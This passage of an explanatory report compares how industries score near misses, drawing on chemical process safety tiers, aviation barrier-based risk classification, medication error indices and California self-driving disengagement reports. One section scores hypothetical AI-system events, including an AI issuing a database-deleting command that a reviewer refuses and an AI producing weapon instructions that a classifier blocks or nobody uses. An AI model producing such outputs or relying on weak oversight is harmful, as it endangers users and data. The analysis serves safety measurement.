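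The Board found eight earlier serious releases from the same blowdown system between 1994 and 2004. Two caught fire, and the other six each produced a vapour cloud at or near ground level that could have exploded if ignited. Most start-ups of the tower in the previous five years had also run with abnormally high levels or pressures, and managers had not investigated them as near misses.

Under the current rules, a vapour cloud that forms a flammable mixture where workers could be is a discharge to an unsafe location, so any of the six clouds that was large enough would have been a Tier 1 or Tier 2 event. The abnormal start-ups would have been Tier 3 excursions. The refinery's managers instead relied heavily on its low rate of personal injuries, which the Board criticised as a misleading guide to the risk of a major accident. A better count might not have prevented the accident, because the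 Board found that the company had passed up opportunities to connect the unit to a flare. But it would have shown that the tower often came close to sending liquid to the stack, and that nothing in the design kept the vapour from igniting outside.

### Leading or lagging

Safety managers often divide indicators into lagging ones, which record past harm, and leading ones, which warn of future harm. Tier 1 is clearly lagging and most of Tier 4 is clearly leading, but Tier 3 is harder to place. The trade magazine Chemical Processing described Tiers 3 and 4 as leading indicators in an article on the second edition of the standard. CCPS says that a near miss could count as lagging because it is usually an actual incident, but that many companies use near misses as a substitute for a leading measure. It also describes Tier 2 events as leading indicators for Tier 1.

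The sociologist Andrew Hopkins examined this confusion in *Thinking About Process Safety Indicators* (2009). He compared two documents published after Texas City, the report of the independent panel that BP set up under James Baker and a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, and found that they did not use "leading" and "lagging" consistently. This is partly because there are three things to measure, namely whether a plant does its safety checks, how many faults the checks find, and how many faults come to light only when something goes wrong. The number of faults found by checks is a leading indicator of accidents but a lagging indicator of maintenance. Hopkins concluded that the label matters little and that companies should look for measures of how well their controls are working.

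The journal *Safety Science* published his article with a set of replies. John Wreathall, who helped draw the first sketch of the Swiss cheese model, titled his reply "Leading? Lagging? Whatever!" Johnny Dyreborg was more willing to keep the distinction between leading and lagging indicators, because it raises a causal question. If a company says one indicator leads another, it can check whether a change in the first is followed by a change in the second.

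Hopkins seems right about the individual event. A working trip comes after a failure of the controls and before a possible overflow, so it is a lagging indicator of the failure and a leading indicator of the overflow. CCPS now cites him when it calls the line between leading and lagging "indistinct" for Tiers 3 and 4. But Dyreborg's question still matters for anyone reading a trend. A rise in demands may mean that the controls are getting worse, which should make overflows more likely, or that staff have started to report demands they used to ignore. CCPS says that an early rise in near-miss reports is a good sign for this second reason. The two explanations call for opposite responses, and the total doesn't show which is right. Automatic records of trips help because they don't depend on anyone's willingness to report.

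### Why the counts stay inside the company

The American Petroleum Institute considers Tiers 1 and 2 suitable for nationwide public reporting and intends Tiers 3 and 4 for internal use at individual facilities. It made the same division in the first edition, *Process Safety Performance Indicators for the Refining and Petrochemical Industries* (2010). CCPS allows a site to share its Tier 3 figures with its local community, but says they are too specific to each facility to compare across the industry.

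For Tiers 1 and 2, a company can calculate a rate by dividing its events by the hours its staff worked and multiplying by 200,000, roughly the hours a hundred full-time workers work in a year. The same rate would mean little for demands. A plant with four hundred trips will have more demands than one with forty, even if the extra trips make it safer. A plant that sets a narrow safe operating limit will record more excursions than one that runs the same process with a wide limit. If regulators or investors ranked plants by their demand rates, the easiest way for a plant to improve its rank would be to widen its limits or remove a trip.

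Company conventions affect even the public tiers. CCPS describes an operator who finds a ten-barrel spill of solvent that was not there on the last round two hours earlier. If the company assumes all of it escaped within an hour, the spill is Tier 1. If it assumes the leak began just after the last round, the rate is five barrels an hour and the spill is Tier 2. CCPS permits either assumption, as long as the company always uses the same one.

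## How aviation scores events by the barriers that were left

A plant that counts demands gives the same weight to a trip that still had a relief valve behind it and a trip that was the tank's last protection. Airlines also collect reports of events that ended without harm, and they need to know which few came close to a crash. A widely taught way to find those events is to score each report by the barriers that were left.

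ARMS (Aviation Risk Management Solutions), an airline industry working group, developed this method between 2007 and 2010. The group objected to the usual practice of multiplying an event's severity by its likelihood, because analysts differed on what the severity and likelihood should refer to.

Nisula (2010), in *How to Risk Assess Using the New ARMS Methodology*, uses an exercise from a course by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, to illustrate the problem. An Airbus A310 about to leave the gate spills fuel over an area 25 metres by 5. In the model answer, the risk is a fire, with a "remote" probability and a "hazardous" severity. Nisula asks whether that rating applies only to A310s, only to this airport or to every fuel spill, and finds no clear answer.

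### Two questions about one event

Analysts using the group's Event Risk Classification (ERC) answer two questions. If the event had escalated into an accident, what would the most credible accident have been? And how effective were the barriers that remained between the event and that accident? The answers select a row and a column:

| Most credible accident | Remaining barriers effective | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
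|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 50 | 102 | 502 | 2,500 |
| Major | 10 | 21 | 101 | 500 |
| Minor injuries or damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The answer to the first question has to be an accident, not a stage on the way to one. Nisula says that an analyst looking at a maintenance error should not stop at the release of an unairworthy aircraft. If the crew find a cigarette end in a lavatory, the analyst should consider a fire that kills people, however unlikely, because the second question accounts for the low probability.

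ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024), a review of the method, calls the scale exponential. Safety departments add up the scores to track an operation's total risk over time, and if the scale ran evenly from 1 to 16, a handful of trivial events would outweigh a near-collision. On the ERC scale, it takes 1,250 events scoring 2 to equal one event scoring 2,500.

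Each step up in severity, apart from the bottom row, multiplies the score by about five. Each step to the right multiplies it by about two, then five, then five again. The columns have verbal labels, but these ratios imply probabilities. If an accident is certain in the last column, its probability is about 20 percent in the "minimal" column, 4 percent in "limited" and 2 percent in "effective". The score is then roughly severity times the chance that the remaining barriers would have failed. In a 2009 version of the matrix, several cells shared the values 20, 100 and 500. Slightly different values, such as 21 and 502, give each of the thirteen cells its own number, so a score also identifies its cell.

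### Failed barriers and barriers that held

Analysts ignore barriers that had already failed. They count the barrier that stopped the event from becoming an accident, because it was still in place, and any working barriers behind it. They judge how many barriers remained and how robust they were.

In the lavatory example, the smoking ban failed, so it does not count. The remaining barriers are the smoke detector, the fire-resistant waste container, the extinguisher and the non-toxic cabin materials. An analyst who judges them effective against a catastrophic fire scores the event 50. The analyst is estimating how likely the remaining barriers were to hold, so the barrier that stopped the event is not rated fully effective just because it worked this time.

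Luck is not supposed to count as a barrier. ICAO's glossary of ARMS terms defines an "undesirable operational state" as a point at which, "excluding providence", only a successful recovery can prevent the accident. But Nisula's own scoring of the fuel spill is less strict. He picks a fire under the aircraft as a major accident and rates the remaining barriers "limited", for a score of 21, which calls for further investigation. His reasons include barriers, such as the ban on ignition sources and the time the cabin would give people to escape. They also include mere timing, since the plane would have left if the fire had started later.

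### Why frequency stays out of the score

Nisula's main objection to the older matrices is that a single historical event has no frequency. An analyst who rates one fuel spill as "remote" is estimating how often something similar will happen, and hundreds of different events could count as similar. It is unclear, for example, whether to include a spill from a Boeing 747, at night or at another airport. ERC avoids this problem by scoring the event in the circumstances in which it happened.

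Leaving frequency out of each score also avoids counting it twice when the scores are added up. Suppose an airline receives twenty reports in a year of the same kind of event, each scoring 20. The total is 400, and if the number of reports doubles, the total doubles to 800. If analysts had also multiplied each score by the number of such events that year, the total would have quadrupled from 8,000 to 32,000, although the risk had only doubled.

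Analysts consider frequency in a separate method, Safety Issue Risk Assessment, which they use for continuing problems such as icing on one type of aircraft. They combine four factors: how often something triggers the problem, how often the barriers fail to keep it from becoming dangerous, how often recovery then fails, and how severe the accident would be. In Nisula's example, the trigger occurs once in 100,000 flights and each set of barriers fails one time in ten, so the estimated accident rate is one in ten million flights. The estimate includes all the barriers because it covers future flights, on which none has failed yet.

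### The European scheme

European law now requires aviation authorities to score reported events by a similar method, the European Risk Classification Scheme (ERCS). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034*, which supplements the EU's 2014 regulation on reporting aviation occurrences, sets out the scheme and directs analysts to assess the risk of an occurrence and "not its actual outcome".

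Severity is a letter that depends on the type of accident and the number of people who could have died. A possible mid-air collision involving an aircraft with more than 100 seats gets an X, the highest. For the probability, analysts use eight barriers with fixed weights:

| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1. Design of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure | 5 |
| 2. Tactical planning | 2 |
| 3. Regulations, procedures and processes | 3 |
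| 4. Situational awareness and action | 2 |
| 5. Warning systems and the response to them | 3 |
| 6. Late recovery | 1 |
| 7. Protections | 1 |
| 8. Low energy, for certain types of accident only | 1 |

The analyst finds the barrier that stopped the event and marks it "stopped". The analyst then marks each later barrier as "remaining" or "failed", and as "known" or "assumed", unless it is "not applicable". Earlier barriers don't count toward the score. The analyst adds the weights of the stopping barrier and the remaining ones, halves the total and rounds up, which gives a barrier score from 0 to 9. Each one-point drop in the score multiplies the risk value by ten.

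Suppose two large airliners are on course to collide, and all the barriers behind the one that stops the event remain:

| What happens | Weights counted | Score | Risk value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A controller notices and turns one aircraft | 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 | X4 | 100 |
| The pilots respond to a collision warning | 3 + 1 + 1 | X3 | 1,000 |
| A pilot sees the other aircraft and swerves | 1 + 1 | X1 | 100,000 |
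| Nobody acts and the aircraft miss each other | 1 | X1 | 100,000 |

The last row gets a point because the Commission's definition of protections includes "intangible barriers or providence". The last-moment swerve and the lucky miss therefore have the same score, in the red, high-risk band, even though one is a catch and the other an uncaught harmless event. Only the record of which barrier stopped the event distinguishes them. Counting providence also puts a lucky miss one step below an actual accident, which scores X0 and has a risk value of 1,000,000.

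*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/2082* (2021) has required national authorities and the EU Aviation Safety Agency to use ERCS since 1 January 2023. They review the risk classification in each report, correct it if necessary and send it to a central European database. If an airline has used the standard ERC matrix, the authority converts the airline's score by a set procedure. Each member state had to report on its use of ERCS by 31 March 2026 and must do so every five years after that.

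### The UK Airprox Board

The UK Airprox Board examines airproxes, incidents in which a pilot or controller thinks that aircraft came close enough to compromise safety. Its *Airprox barrier assessment* rates nine barriers against mid-air collision for every event, including the barriers that failed. Experienced pilots and controllers set each barrier's weight, which depends on the airspace. Pilots seeing and avoiding each other account for 5 percent of the total protection in controlled airspace and 20 percent in uncontrolled Class G airspace. The Board stresses that the weights are opinions, not calculations.

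In 2016 the Board coloured each barrier green, yellow or red for its effectiveness, and black if it was not applicable or could not be assessed. From 2017 it separated barriers that were absent from those that were present but unused. Since 2019 it has rated whether a barrier was available and how well people used it. If only one of two aircraft has a collision warning system, the barrier is partly available, but it can still be rated green overall if the pilot of the equipped aircraft uses the warning to avoid the other aircraft in time.

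Taken together, airprox assessments show how often controllers, warning systems and pilots' lookout each fell short, at least in reported events, whereas ERC scores show only how much risk was left in each event. The Board warns that assessments from before and after its changes of method are not directly comparable.

### Scoring the four cases

ICAO notes that ARMS designed ERC for aviation only, and that each organisation first needs a model of its own barriers. Applying the matrix to AI systems is therefore only an illustration. It assumes that weapon instructions could lead to a catastrophic accident and that losing the live database is equivalent to a major accident.

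For the blocked answer, suppose the classifier misses one such reply in fifty and the check on the user's account misses half of those. The other figures are the same as before: a careful reviewer misses one dangerous command in ten, a distracted one misses nineteen in twenty, and the copy of the data fails nine times in ten. Each event then goes in the column closest to the probability that all its remaining barriers would fail.

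| Event | Remaining barriers | Chance that all fail | ERC score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The blocked answer | Classifier and account check | 1 percent | 50 |
| The refused command, careful reviewer | Reviewer and copy | 9 percent | 21 or 101 |
| The refused command, distracted reviewer | Reviewer and copy | About 86 percent | 500 |
| The deletion that hit nothing | Copy | 90 percent | 500 |
| The unused answer | None | 100 percent | 2,500 |

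None of these events caused harm, but their scores differ by a factor of up to 119. The distracted reviewer's catch scores the same as the deletion that hit nothing, because a reviewer who nearly always approves adds almost no protection. Recording one as a success and the other as a failure would obscure how similar the risks were. The careful reviewer's catch has two possible scores because 9 percent is about midway, proportionally, between the 4 percent implied by "limited" and the 20 percent implied by "minimal". Two competent analysts could agree on every fact and still give scores that differ by a factor of almost five.

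The scores for the last two events also depend on how analysts answer the first question. Nisula tells them to treat most of the circumstances as fixed. If they treat the database's new location as fixed, the command could not have deleted anything, so there was no credible accident and the score is 1. Under the earlier rule for judging luck, the score is 500, because nobody moved the database to protect it.

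A dangerous answer that nobody used is harder to score, because even with no barriers left, perhaps only one in a thousand users would act on the instructions. An analyst who follows Nisula's advice not to filter out improbable accidents would score it 2,500, while one who thinks an attack was not credible would score it 1. The matrix works best when an accident is very likely once the barriers are gone. For dangerous AI outputs, the chance that anyone acts on them needs its own estimate, as in the earlier counterfactual test.

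### Where analysts can disagree

Nisula concedes that deciding whether an event could have become an accident, and how strong the remaining barriers were, still takes judgement. But he argues that ERC makes these judgements visible, so others can dispute them. ICAO agrees that some subjectivity remains, but considers the ratings far less subjective than those in a typical risk matrix if experts with operational experience make them.

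Neither Nisula's presentation nor ICAO's review measures how often two analysts give the same event the same score. An airline could check this by having several analysts separately score the same fifty reports. Agreement on the colour band would be enough to decide which events to investigate, but tracking the total score over a year requires closer agreement. If one analyst scores an event 500 and another would score it 101, the difference could change the total by more than a hundred minor events would.

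Analysts must also judge which accident the event could have become. Nisula's example is a landing in a rainstorm, which could have ended in a slow overrun with many injuries, a collision with structures that killed several people, or a fast overrun that killed nearly everyone on board. ERC analysts choose the most credible of these, and moving up one severity row multiplies the score by about five. ERCS analysts look for the "worst likely accident outcome" and determine its severity mostly from the size of the aircraft. This leaves less room for disagreement, and a nearly empty flight is not scored as less severe, because severity depends on the number of potential passengers.

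Because the weights in ERCS are fixed, analysts also don't have to judge how strong each barrier was. However, a barrier in poor condition counts as much as a good one unless the analyst marks it as failed. Analysts still have to make assumptions about barriers that the event never tested. In the collision example, the controller's intervention scores X4 if the analyst assumes the warning system behind it would have worked. Assuming it would have failed changes the score to X2, which makes the risk value a hundred times higher and moves the event from yellow to red. The Commission's ratings distinguish known barrier outcomes from assumed ones, but this makes no difference to the calculation.

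ICAO also objects that ERC relies on a linear model of accidents, in which events pass through one barrier after another. Like the Swiss cheese drawing, this model makes it easy to overlook common-cause failures. An ERC analyst who suspects such a failure can lower the rating of the remaining barriers, but an ERCS analyst can only mark a barrier as failed or leave its weight unchanged.

No one is now responsible for revising ERC. The working group has disbanded, and ICAO says nobody has reviewed the process since 2010. Gallagher (2026), an insurance broker, asks whether a method designed mainly for airlines still fits ICAO's newer guidance on safety data.

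## Medical errors caught in time and errors that did no harm

Aviation analysts score an event by the barriers that remained. Many American hospitals instead sort medication errors by how far each error got, using an index from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP). The council is a group of professional bodies, regulators and patient organisations that first met in 1995.

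The current NCC MERP index (2022) divides events into nine categories, A to I. Category A covers circumstances that could cause an error, such as two drugs in nearly identical boxes. Category B covers errors that did not reach the patient. Forgetting to give a drug always counts as reaching the patient. Categories C and D cover errors that reached the patient without doing harm. An error belongs in D if the patient needed monitoring to confirm that there was no harm, or an intervention to prevent it. Categories E to H cover actual harm, from a temporary problem to one that needs life support, and category I covers errors that may have contributed to a death.

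### One prescribing error in three categories

Suppose a doctor means to prescribe 1 mg of warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, but writes 10 mg. Too much warfarin can cause serious bleeding.

| What happens next | Category | Class of event |
|---|---|---|
| The pharmacist checks the dose against the patient's record and calls the doctor | B | Caught event |
| The pharmacist and the nurse miss the error, but the patient, who has taken warfarin for years, says the tablet is the wrong colour | B | Unplanned catch |
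| The pharmacist and the nurse miss the error, but the patient is away having an X-ray, and the doctor meanwhile cancels the warfarin because of a planned operation | B | Uncaught harmless event |
| The patient takes the tablet, nobody notices and no bleeding follows | C | Uncaught harmless event |
| The patient takes the tablet, a nurse notices later, and blood tests stay normal | D | Uncaught harmless event |
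| The patient takes the tablet, a nurse notices during a routine chart check, and the doctor gives vitamin K before the warfarin takes effect | D | Caught event |

Category B contains all three classes because NCC MERP defines it by where the error stopped, regardless of what stopped it. An error can stay in B by chance alone. According to Gallagher and Melnyk's history of the council, *The National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention* (2020), this suits the index's original purpose, which was to classify errors by the severity of the outcome. But a hospital can't find out how often its checks work by counting the errors in B.

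Category D is mixed too, since the patient with normal blood tests was lucky and the one who received vitamin K was rescued. Whether an error is recorded as C or D can also depend on whether staff noticed it in time to monitor the patient. If they find the overdose only a week later, they will probably record it as C, although the patient was at greater risk without monitoring.

The Oregon Patient Safety Commission, which collects reports from the state's hospitals, nursing homes and pharmacies, uses the same categories. It counts errors in categories A and B as close calls, but not cases like that of a patient with a penicillin allergy who receives a dose and has no reaction. AHRQ's glossary treats that case as an escape by chance. Under an earlier version of the Commission's guide, an error has reached the patient if correcting it delays treatment. So if the pharmacist's call to the doctor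 delayed the warfarin, the check that caught the error would also move it out of category B.

### Asking what stopped the error

Since 2013, the Oregon Patient Safety Commission's pharmacy form has included the question "What prevented the event from reaching the patient?" The five possible answers are "Fail-safe/safeguard worked effectively", action by the person who made the error, action by another member of staff, unknown, and other. If the safeguard answer and another one both seem to apply, the pharmacy should choose the safeguard answer.

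This rule helps when the safeguard is a person. Suppose a pharmacy requires a second pharmacist to check every bag, and that pharmacist finds tablets of the wrong strength. The catch is both a working safeguard and an action by another member of staff. The rule classes it as a safeguard, which fits the definition of a caught event. The rule helps less if a warning appears while a pharmacist is already correcting the dose. Under the rule, the pharmacy would credit the warning even though it made no difference.

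The listed answers do not include chance, so a pharmacy would have to describe harm avoided by luck under "other". Pharmacies also skip the question if the error reached the patient, so the question collects no information on why a category C error did no harm.

Pennsylvania splits category B into two codes, B1 and B2. Magee, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Near-Miss Event Analysis Enhances the Barcode Medication Administration Process*, give two reasons why an event may not reach a patient, "chance alone or active recovery efforts by caregivers". They count events in both codes and in category A as near misses, and divide the total by the number of events that caused harm to get a "Good Catch ratio". The ratio therefore counts lucky escapes and hazards that have not yet led to an error as good catches.

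### Intercepted errors in two Boston hospitals

Two companion articles from 1995 separate errors that staff stopped from errors that happened to do no harm. *Incidence of Adverse Drug Events and Potential Adverse Drug Events* (Bates, 1995) covered all 4,031 adult admissions to eleven hospital units over six months. Nurse investigators visited the units at least daily to ask staff about errors and read every patient's chart. Two reviewers independently judged whether each incident was an adverse drug event (an injury from a drug) or a potential one (an error that could have caused injury but did not). They identified 247 adverse drug events, 70 of them caused by errors, and 194 potential ones.

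For *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (1995), Leape, Bates and colleagues then interviewed the people involved in the 264 events that came from errors. They counted more errors (334) than events because one overdose can involve a doctor who orders it, a pharmacist who dispenses it and a nurse who gives it.

| Stage of the error | Errors | Intercepted | Not intercepted, no injury | Injury |
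|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | 130 | 63 (48%) | 26 | 41 |
| Copying out the order | 40 | 13 (33%) | 25 | 2 |
| Dispensing | 38 | 13 (34%) | 21 | 4 |
| Giving the drug | 126 | 2 (2%) | 84 | 40 |
| All stages | 334 | 91 (27%) | 156 | 87 |

Staff had intercepted only 37 percent of the errors that ended without injury. A hospital that counted every error without injury as a catch would have credited its staff with nearly three times as many catches as they made. Of the 243 errors that nobody intercepted, 64 percent did no harm, so the absence of injury was weak evidence that a check had worked. The 64 percent figure depends on the reviewers' judgement, because the researchers included only errors that they considered capable of causing injury.

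Staff caught early errors much more often. A doctor's mistake has to get past a pharmacist and a nurse, but usually only the patient can catch a mistake made at the bedside. Staff intercepted 35 of the 50 wrong doses that doctors ordered, but only 2 of the 34 that arose when nurses gave the drug. Bates reports that none of the errors at this last stage were intercepted, while the companion article reports 2 percent.

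Nurses made 86 percent of the interceptions and pharmacists 12 percent. Some of the interceptions may have been unplanned, because these figures do not separate nurses who were doing a required check from nurses who happened to notice something wrong.

Even required checks could be weak. At one of the hospitals, staff were supposed to check for allergies at every stage, but they had to do it by hand, using information scattered across the patient's records. In some cases a doctor ordered a drug directly below a note that the patient was allergic to it. Across the study, nurses intercepted ten orders for drugs to which the patient had a known allergy but gave the drug in five other cases, so they missed one in three. The researchers could calculate this rate only because they had looked for the misses as well as the catches.

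### When the count rises because the recording improves

Many hospitals now use barcodes for the last check. A nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug, and the software warns of a mismatch. Blue Mountain Health System, which runs two hospitals in Pennsylvania, adapted its scanning software to record more of these events. Between 2011 and 2012, reports of medication errors rose from 77 to 210 at one hospital and from 77 to 105 at the other, according to Magee and colleagues. Near misses rose from 20.5 to 78.6 percent of the reports.

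If those percentages apply to the two hospitals together, near misses rose from about 32 to about 248, while reports of errors that reached patients fell from about 122 to 67. If nurses had simply become more careless, we would expect both numbers to rise. Most likely, the software recorded near misses that nobody would previously have reported, although the hospitals also added scanning to their drug cabinets in 2012, which may have caught more errors.

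Some of the recorded errors may not have been close to harming anyone. To save a few clicks, nurses were scanning a new patient while the previous patient's record was still open. The software logged a wrong-patient error, although the nurse might have been holding the right drug for the person in the bed. These alarms still revealed a bad habit, but counting them as cases where the scanner was needed would exaggerate how often it stopped a wrong dose.

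Blue Mountain's near misses fell by 52.9 percent from January 2014 to December 2016. By then it had extended its wireless network to rooms where the scanners could not connect, and put stop signs on the mobile computers to remind nurses to scan the patient first. The share of nurses scanning at the bedside rose from 97.7 to 99.6 percent in a year. This makes a real improvement more plausible, because near misses can also fall when staff stop using the scanner.

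Larger counts call for similar caution. In Relias Media's *Study Near-miss Barcode Medication Errors to Prevent Worse Events* (2018), Ellen Deutsch of Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority says that a rise in reports may only reflect better reporting, much as CCPS says about chemical plants. In *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025*, Kepner and Jones (2026) counted 326,672 reports to the state in 2025, 3.6 percent more than in 2024, but warn that yearly changes may come from differences in reporting. For much the same reason, NCC MERP said in 2002 that comparing hospitals by their medication error rates has no value.

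### Planned and unplanned recovery

Tjerk van der Schaaf, whose model the Institute of Medicine adopted, has studied what happens after a failure and before any harm. In *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting*, he and Kanse define near misses as situations that could have become accidents without "timely and effective recovery". Under this definition, a wrong warfarin dose that a patient takes without bleeding is a near miss only if someone intervened.

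Researchers in this tradition also count an organisation's own checks as recovery. They distinguish this planned recovery, which corresponds to caught events, from informal, unplanned recovery, which corresponds to unplanned catches. Researchers who studied 31 near misses in a hospital pharmacy concluded that extra checks were worthwhile, but that the pharmacy also had to support unplanned recovery because procedures did not cover every problem.

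Missed chances to catch an error are also informative. Researchers reviewed 52 medication errors that had killed or severely harmed patients and identified 127 missed, failed or absent opportunities to recover, an average of 2.4 per error. The 94 planned opportunities failed mostly for organisational reasons, and the 33 unplanned ones mostly because of human factors. A hospital can redesign a required check that keeps failing, but it has less control over whether someone notices an error by chance.

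Noticing an error is also only part of recovering from it. *Attempting to protect self and patient*, a study of intensive care nurses, describes a version of the Eindhoven model in which a nurse identifies an error, interrupts it and then corrects it. In the Boston study, nurses and pharmacists sometimes identified an error but failed to stop it. Some questioned an order, were rebuffed by the doctor and knew of no workable procedure for resolving the disagreement. Leape and colleagues attributed four errors to this problem.

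### Praise, investigation or both

Staff often see no need to follow up an error that was caught. Krista Miller, Blue Mountain's pharmacy director, told Relias Media that she often hears the attitude "It was caught in time, so we're okay". She disagrees, because the next error may get through. Asante, a health system, encourages staff to report near misses through a "good catch" programme that recognises and rewards those who do.

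*Near Misses*, an article for cancer nurses, gives the example of a nurse who fetches a bag of fentanyl instead of morphine for a patient's pain pump. A colleague doing the required double-check spots the mistake before anyone connects the bag. The colleague deserves credit, but praise alone would not explain why the nurse picked up the wrong drug. After a similar near miss at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, a review group found that the drug cabinet stored narcotics by bag volume, which made different drugs easy to confuse. Further reports of the same problem helped the hospital justify funding for more storage.

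Few hospitals could examine every catch this closely. Memorial Sloan Kettering recorded 7,889 events in 2009, and 35 percent of them were near misses. A group there read all the medication reports every two weeks to find patterns that merited an investigation, which takes less work than examining each catch closely.

Investigations can also single out the wrong people. Blue Mountain interviewed nurses who had more scanning errors than others and gave them extra training, an approach that Miller describes as not punitive. But a nurse who scans every dose will record more near misses than one who skips the scanner, so a manager who looks only at the totals could mistake the more careful nurse for the less careful one.

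These objections concern how hospitals investigate, and they do little to weaken the case for doing both. Praise encourages the person who caught the error, but the person who made it also needs to be told. Leape and colleagues found that doctors and nurses received little follow-up information about drug errors, even when staff had discovered them. If a nurse stopped an overdose, the doctor who ordered it might never find out and could write the same order the next day.

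## Autonomous vehicle disengagements as records of human-caught failures

Most self-driving cars being tested in California carry a test driver, who watches the road and takes over if the car gets into trouble. Since 2014, the state has required companies to report these takeovers, whereas hospitals learn about many caught errors only because someone chooses to report them. Claims Journal (2020) called the takeover reports the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public.

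### What companies had to report

The rule appears in the California Code of Regulations as *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*. It defined a disengagement as a switch out of autonomous mode either "when a failure of the autonomous technology is detected" or when safe operation required the test driver to "take immediate manual control of the vehicle". Companies testing cars with nobody in the driver's seat had to report a disengagement when the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required one.

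By 1 January each year, companies sent the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) a summary of the twelve months to the end of November. For each disengagement, the summary gave the type of road, the cause in plain language, and whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated it. It also gave the miles each car had driven autonomously.

When the technology initiates a disengagement by handing back control, it has detected its own failure. When the driver takes over unprompted, the car may not have detected a problem, and the driver may have been the last barrier.

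### What changed in 2026

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* replaces the annual disengagement report with several narrower reports, most of them monthly.

Companies testing with a driver must now report each takeover in response to a malfunction that keeps the automated system from "reliably performing its portion of the dynamic driving task". Regulators use "dynamic driving task" to mean the moment-to-moment work of driving, such as steering, braking and watching the road. Degraded performance counts as well as complete failure. This duty began 120 days after the rules took effect. Counting from the day of adoption, that was 26 August, so the first reports would be due in September.

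The DMV wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it dropped disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", since they included precautionary and routine takeovers. It also wrote that the old rule had covered any deactivation of autonomous mode, but the rule's wording covered only detected failures and takeovers that safety required. A company that reported every takeover and one that reported only the necessary ones could both have believed they were following the rule.

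The new wording is similarly ambiguous, because a car can drive badly when nothing is broken. The Robot Report, a trade site, listed the causes of the 63 disengagements that Waymo, Google's former self-driving car project, reported for 2017. Hardware caused 13 and software 9. The others were 19 unwanted manoeuvres, 16 errors of perception, 5 wrong predictions about other road users, and 1 case of someone else driving recklessly. Waymo would have had 22 failures to report if "malfunction" means only a hardware or software fault, and 62 if it also includes poor decisions by working software.

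Under the old wording, a company could argue that safety had not required a takeover if its own simulation showed that nothing would have happened without one. The new rule closes this gap by requiring companies to report every relevant failure "irrespective of the results of simulations".

They must also report hard braking by the automated system on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. The report gives the type of object the system perceived, its distance and the closing speed. If a car closing at 12 metres per second braked for a pedestrian 18 metres ahead, the DMV can work out that it was 1.5 seconds from impact. "No recognized object" is also a permitted entry, which suggests a false positive.

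The rules may change again. According to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, the California Teamsters union has vowed legal action, and leading state and federal policymakers have promised to overturn the rules.

### Why miles per disengagement misleads

Journalists and companies usually divided the miles driven by the number of disengagements and treated the result as a score. The scores below come from The Robot Report and from *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go...*, an analysis by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog. Each year ends on 30 November.

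| Company | Year | Test miles | Miles per disengagement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2018 | 1,271,587 | 11,017 | The Robot Report |
| Waymo | 2025 | 3,346,709 | 19,234 | Consumer Watchdog |
| Zoox | 2018 | 30,764 | 1,923 | The Robot Report |
| Zoox | 2020 | 102,521 | 1,627 | The Robot Report |
| Zoox | 2025 | 1,213,646 | 60,682 | Consumer Watchdog |
| Nuro | 2024 | 210,544 | 2,044 | Consumer Watchdog |
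| Nuro | 2025 | 157,561 | 646 | Consumer Watchdog |

The DMV warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) that disengagement reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Ranking companies by the 2025 figures would make Zoox look three times as safe as Waymo and 94 times as safe as Nuro. The reports leave out driving under a commercial deployment permit, so Waymo's figure excludes its paid robotaxi service. A company that moves its easiest routes into commercial service will test on the harder ones, and its score may fall even as its cars improve.

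The mix of roads matters too, because city streets with pedestrians are much harder to drive than motorways, according to the robotics site Robohub. Companies also count disengagements differently, because the regulation defined the term but left each company to judge when safety had required a takeover. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called disengagements a "messy statistic" because different teams report different things.

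Consumer Watchdog treats Nuro's drop from 2,044 to 646 miles per disengagement as evidence that its cars are not ready. Comparing a company with its own past removes some of the differences between companies, but Nuro may have changed its roads, its vehicles or its instructions to drivers between the two years. Apple went from about 1 mile per disengagement to 118 in a single year, according to Claims Journal, while sharply cutting its test mileage. Better software alone is unlikely to explain a hundredfold improvement.

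Instructions to drivers matter most for safety. According to Robohub, companies typically tell test drivers to take over if they have any doubt, and what counts as doubt varies between drivers and companies. Many takeovers are therefore false positives, which a sensible company will accept.

Suppose that in 100,000 miles a car gets into 100 situations that would worry an attentive driver, and that in five of them it would hit something if the driver didn't take over. Drivers who take over every time prevent all five collisions, and the company reports 1,000 miles per disengagement. The company then tells drivers to wait until they are sure. Over the same distance, they take over ten times, prevent four of the collisions and react too late to prevent the fifth. The company now reports 10,000 miles per disengagement, although the software is unchanged and there has been one more crash.

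### Replaying the takeover

A better measure is what would have happened if the driver had not taken over, the counterfactual test described earlier. The company simulates the drive from the recorded state of the road at the moment of the takeover, with the driving software still in control. It checks whether the simulated car touches anything and, if it does, estimates how badly anyone would be hurt.

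Google was already replaying driver takeovers in a simulator for its first report to California, which covered about 424,000 miles up to November 2015. The technology detected a failure and handed back control 272 times, and test drivers took over for safety another 69 times. The replays showed that the car would have hit something in 13 of those 69 takeovers, including a traffic cone in two cases. According to the simulator, the other 56 takeovers were precautions.

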